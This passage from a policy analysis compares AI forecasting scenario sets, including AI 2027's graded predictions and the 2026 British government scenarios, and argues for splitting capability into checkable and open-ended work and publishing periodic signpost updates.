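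The annex is still a good model for other teams, because a department that tested a policy against "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" can see from it that the result no longer applies to "Take-Off".

### Revising a set before it is finished

The Centre for Future Generations revised its scenarios while still writing them. It shared a first draft with its experts in September 2024 and held structured feedback sessions in November. Their objections led it to add a long stand-off as a second ending to its arms-race scenario. After DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, the centre took DeepSeek's and Alibaba's progress as a sign that America's lead could narrow and development could spread to more countries, so it updated an ending of its Take-off scenario to match.

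The two changes received different amounts of scrutiny. Outside experts had argued for the stand-off, but the centre acknowledges that it incorporated DeepSeek's release only in its final reviews, without structured outside feedback. A team making such a late change could send its reviewers only the altered pages and ask for comments within a week.

DeepSeek also exposed a problem with one of the centre's measurable definitions. The centre counts a downloadable model as powerful if its training used more than 10²⁷ calculations. It estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used less than half of that, so DeepSeek's model can't have reached the threshold. An event important enough to change an ending would therefore not have triggered the centre's signpost for open models. The threshold measures the computing power used in training, but DeepSeek mattered because its model performed so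 well with so little of it. A threshold based on what the model could do would have worked better.

### AI 2027's record

The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are following it and how fast, and then adjusting the forecast. In February 2026, it applied this method to AI 2027's predictions for 2025.

For each number, the group compared the real pace with the pace in the story. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the best score in the story rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real best was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year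 instead of $18 billion.

Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of AI 2027's pace. It averaged the results by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The group judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. The exceptions included the leading company's lead over its rivals, which is three to nine months in the story, while the group estimated the real lead among American companies at two months at most.

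Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Some of the increase may come from a change in grading, because they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also recorded a clear miss. AI 2027 has China concentrating its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this.

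The authors' expectations moved further than the grades did:

| Date in 2026 | Progress compared with AI 2027 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the pace | AI automates coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April | About 65% of the pace | AI automates coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August | 70–90% of the pace | Slightly earlier than in April |
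| November | AI's effect on research is five months ahead | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027 (all authors) |

The dates for coding are medians, and coding counts as automated when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to faster growth in the length of task AI could complete and to Kokotajlo's impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The November forecast is for a harder milestone, so the forecasters' views changed by even more than the dates suggest. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

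Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made that forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

An outcome with a 4% chance sometimes happens, but the authors treated this one as a sign that their model was wrong and started looking for the fault. This is an ordinary failed forecast, and they deserve credit for publishing numbers that could be proved wrong. The failure is less certain than it looks, because it rests mainly on one estimate of one company. METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about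 1.2, which is much less remarkable.

### Testing the 2026 British set against late 2026

The Government Office for Science published its new scenario set on 15 June 2026. Within four months, a proof produced by AI cast doubt on part of the slowest scenario, Slow Burn, in which AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights".

*The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a version that a computer can check. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Progress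 in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, so events in 2026 can't rule out the slowdown. But AI will still be able to produce such proofs in 2030, so the scenario needs to assume a different limit on AI.

The limit looks much more plausible for other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports that it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

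These results measure different things, since a famous proof is a single success and Epoch AI's scores are averages over one organisation's tasks. But part of the difference comes from the work itself. A computer can check a proof, so failed attempts waste little of anyone's time, whereas someone has to read a research report carefully to see that it misses the point. Training widens the gap because, as the British office notes in its glossary, AI learns more efficiently where it gets reliable feedback at scale.

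The office already describes both abilities in its stories, but gives them one capability score:

| Scenarios | Checkable problems | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Better than experts | Worse than skilled people |
| Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Far better than experts | About as good as an average person at most tasks, with people setting the direction |
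| Take-Off | A large advantage over experts | Better than experts |

The two abilities rise together from row to row. In late 2026, AI's mathematics resembles the second row or even the third, while its open-ended work is closer to the first. A middling score of 3 wouldn't describe either ability accurately. The office could defend Slow Burn by saying that "novel insights" refers only to open-ended work, but a reader can't tell that from the score. Scoring the two abilities on separate axes would make the distinction explicit.

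It would also show that the set lacks a scenario in which AI in 2030 settles mathematical conjectures, writes all software and finds security flaws better than any expert, but still can't be trusted to set a strategy or judge which findings matter. In that future, programmers would be at much greater risk than managers of losing their jobs. The office's evidence supports this, since 79% of conversations with Anthropic's coding tool involved automating work and only 21% assisting a person, while AI is more likely to complement managers and officials. An employment department might then need a large retraining scheme for a few professions, which none of the present scenarios would lead it to design. A security department could face very powerful cyberattacks without the economic boom that comes with more capable AI in the Augmented Growth scenario.

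The extra axis would double the number of high and low combinations from 64 to 128, or raise it to 96 if the office ruled out AI that is good at open-ended work but poor at checkable problems. The split would be worth the extra combinations only if the gap between the two kinds of work lasts. Two Claude models have already reached a contractor's level at one of Epoch AI's tasks, analysing a data centre, so performance on open-ended work may catch up quickly. Repeating Epoch AI's test every six months would be a good signpost, and the office could merge the axes again if the gap closed.

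The set's fastest scenario may also be too slow. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They could be wrong again, in either direction, but a department wanting to prepare for their forecast would have no British scenario to use. Labels such as "progress continues" also date quickly. In March 2025, Todd projected the trend to the end of 2026, and he later found that his numbers were too low.

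### How often to revise

Revising a scenario set after every surprising development in AI would make it useless as a common reference. If the office rewrote its scenarios every few months, the Department of Health and Social Care would have to adapt them again each time or use a version that other departments had abandoned. Policies tested against different versions would also be hard to compare.

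Waiting to revise a set also has drawbacks. A department that relied on the 2023 set until June 2026 was planning with scenarios written before AI could do even short software tasks reliably. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, which suits a small group whose readers want its latest opinion. But a department doesn't need to retest a retraining scheme each time Kokotajlo's median forecast changes.

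A government could check its scenarios more often than it revises them. It could leave the stories and axes alone for two years, but publish a dated note every six months giving the current value of each signpost and listing any sentence that events have made out of date. In the note for late 2026, the office would correct the line about novel insights in Slow Burn and warn that some forecasters expect a take-off before 2029. It would bring forward a full revision only if a shared premise failed or events moved outside the range of an axis. When it did revise, it could keep the old names for scenarios that had barely changed, so that departments would not have to work out which of their earlier tests still counted.
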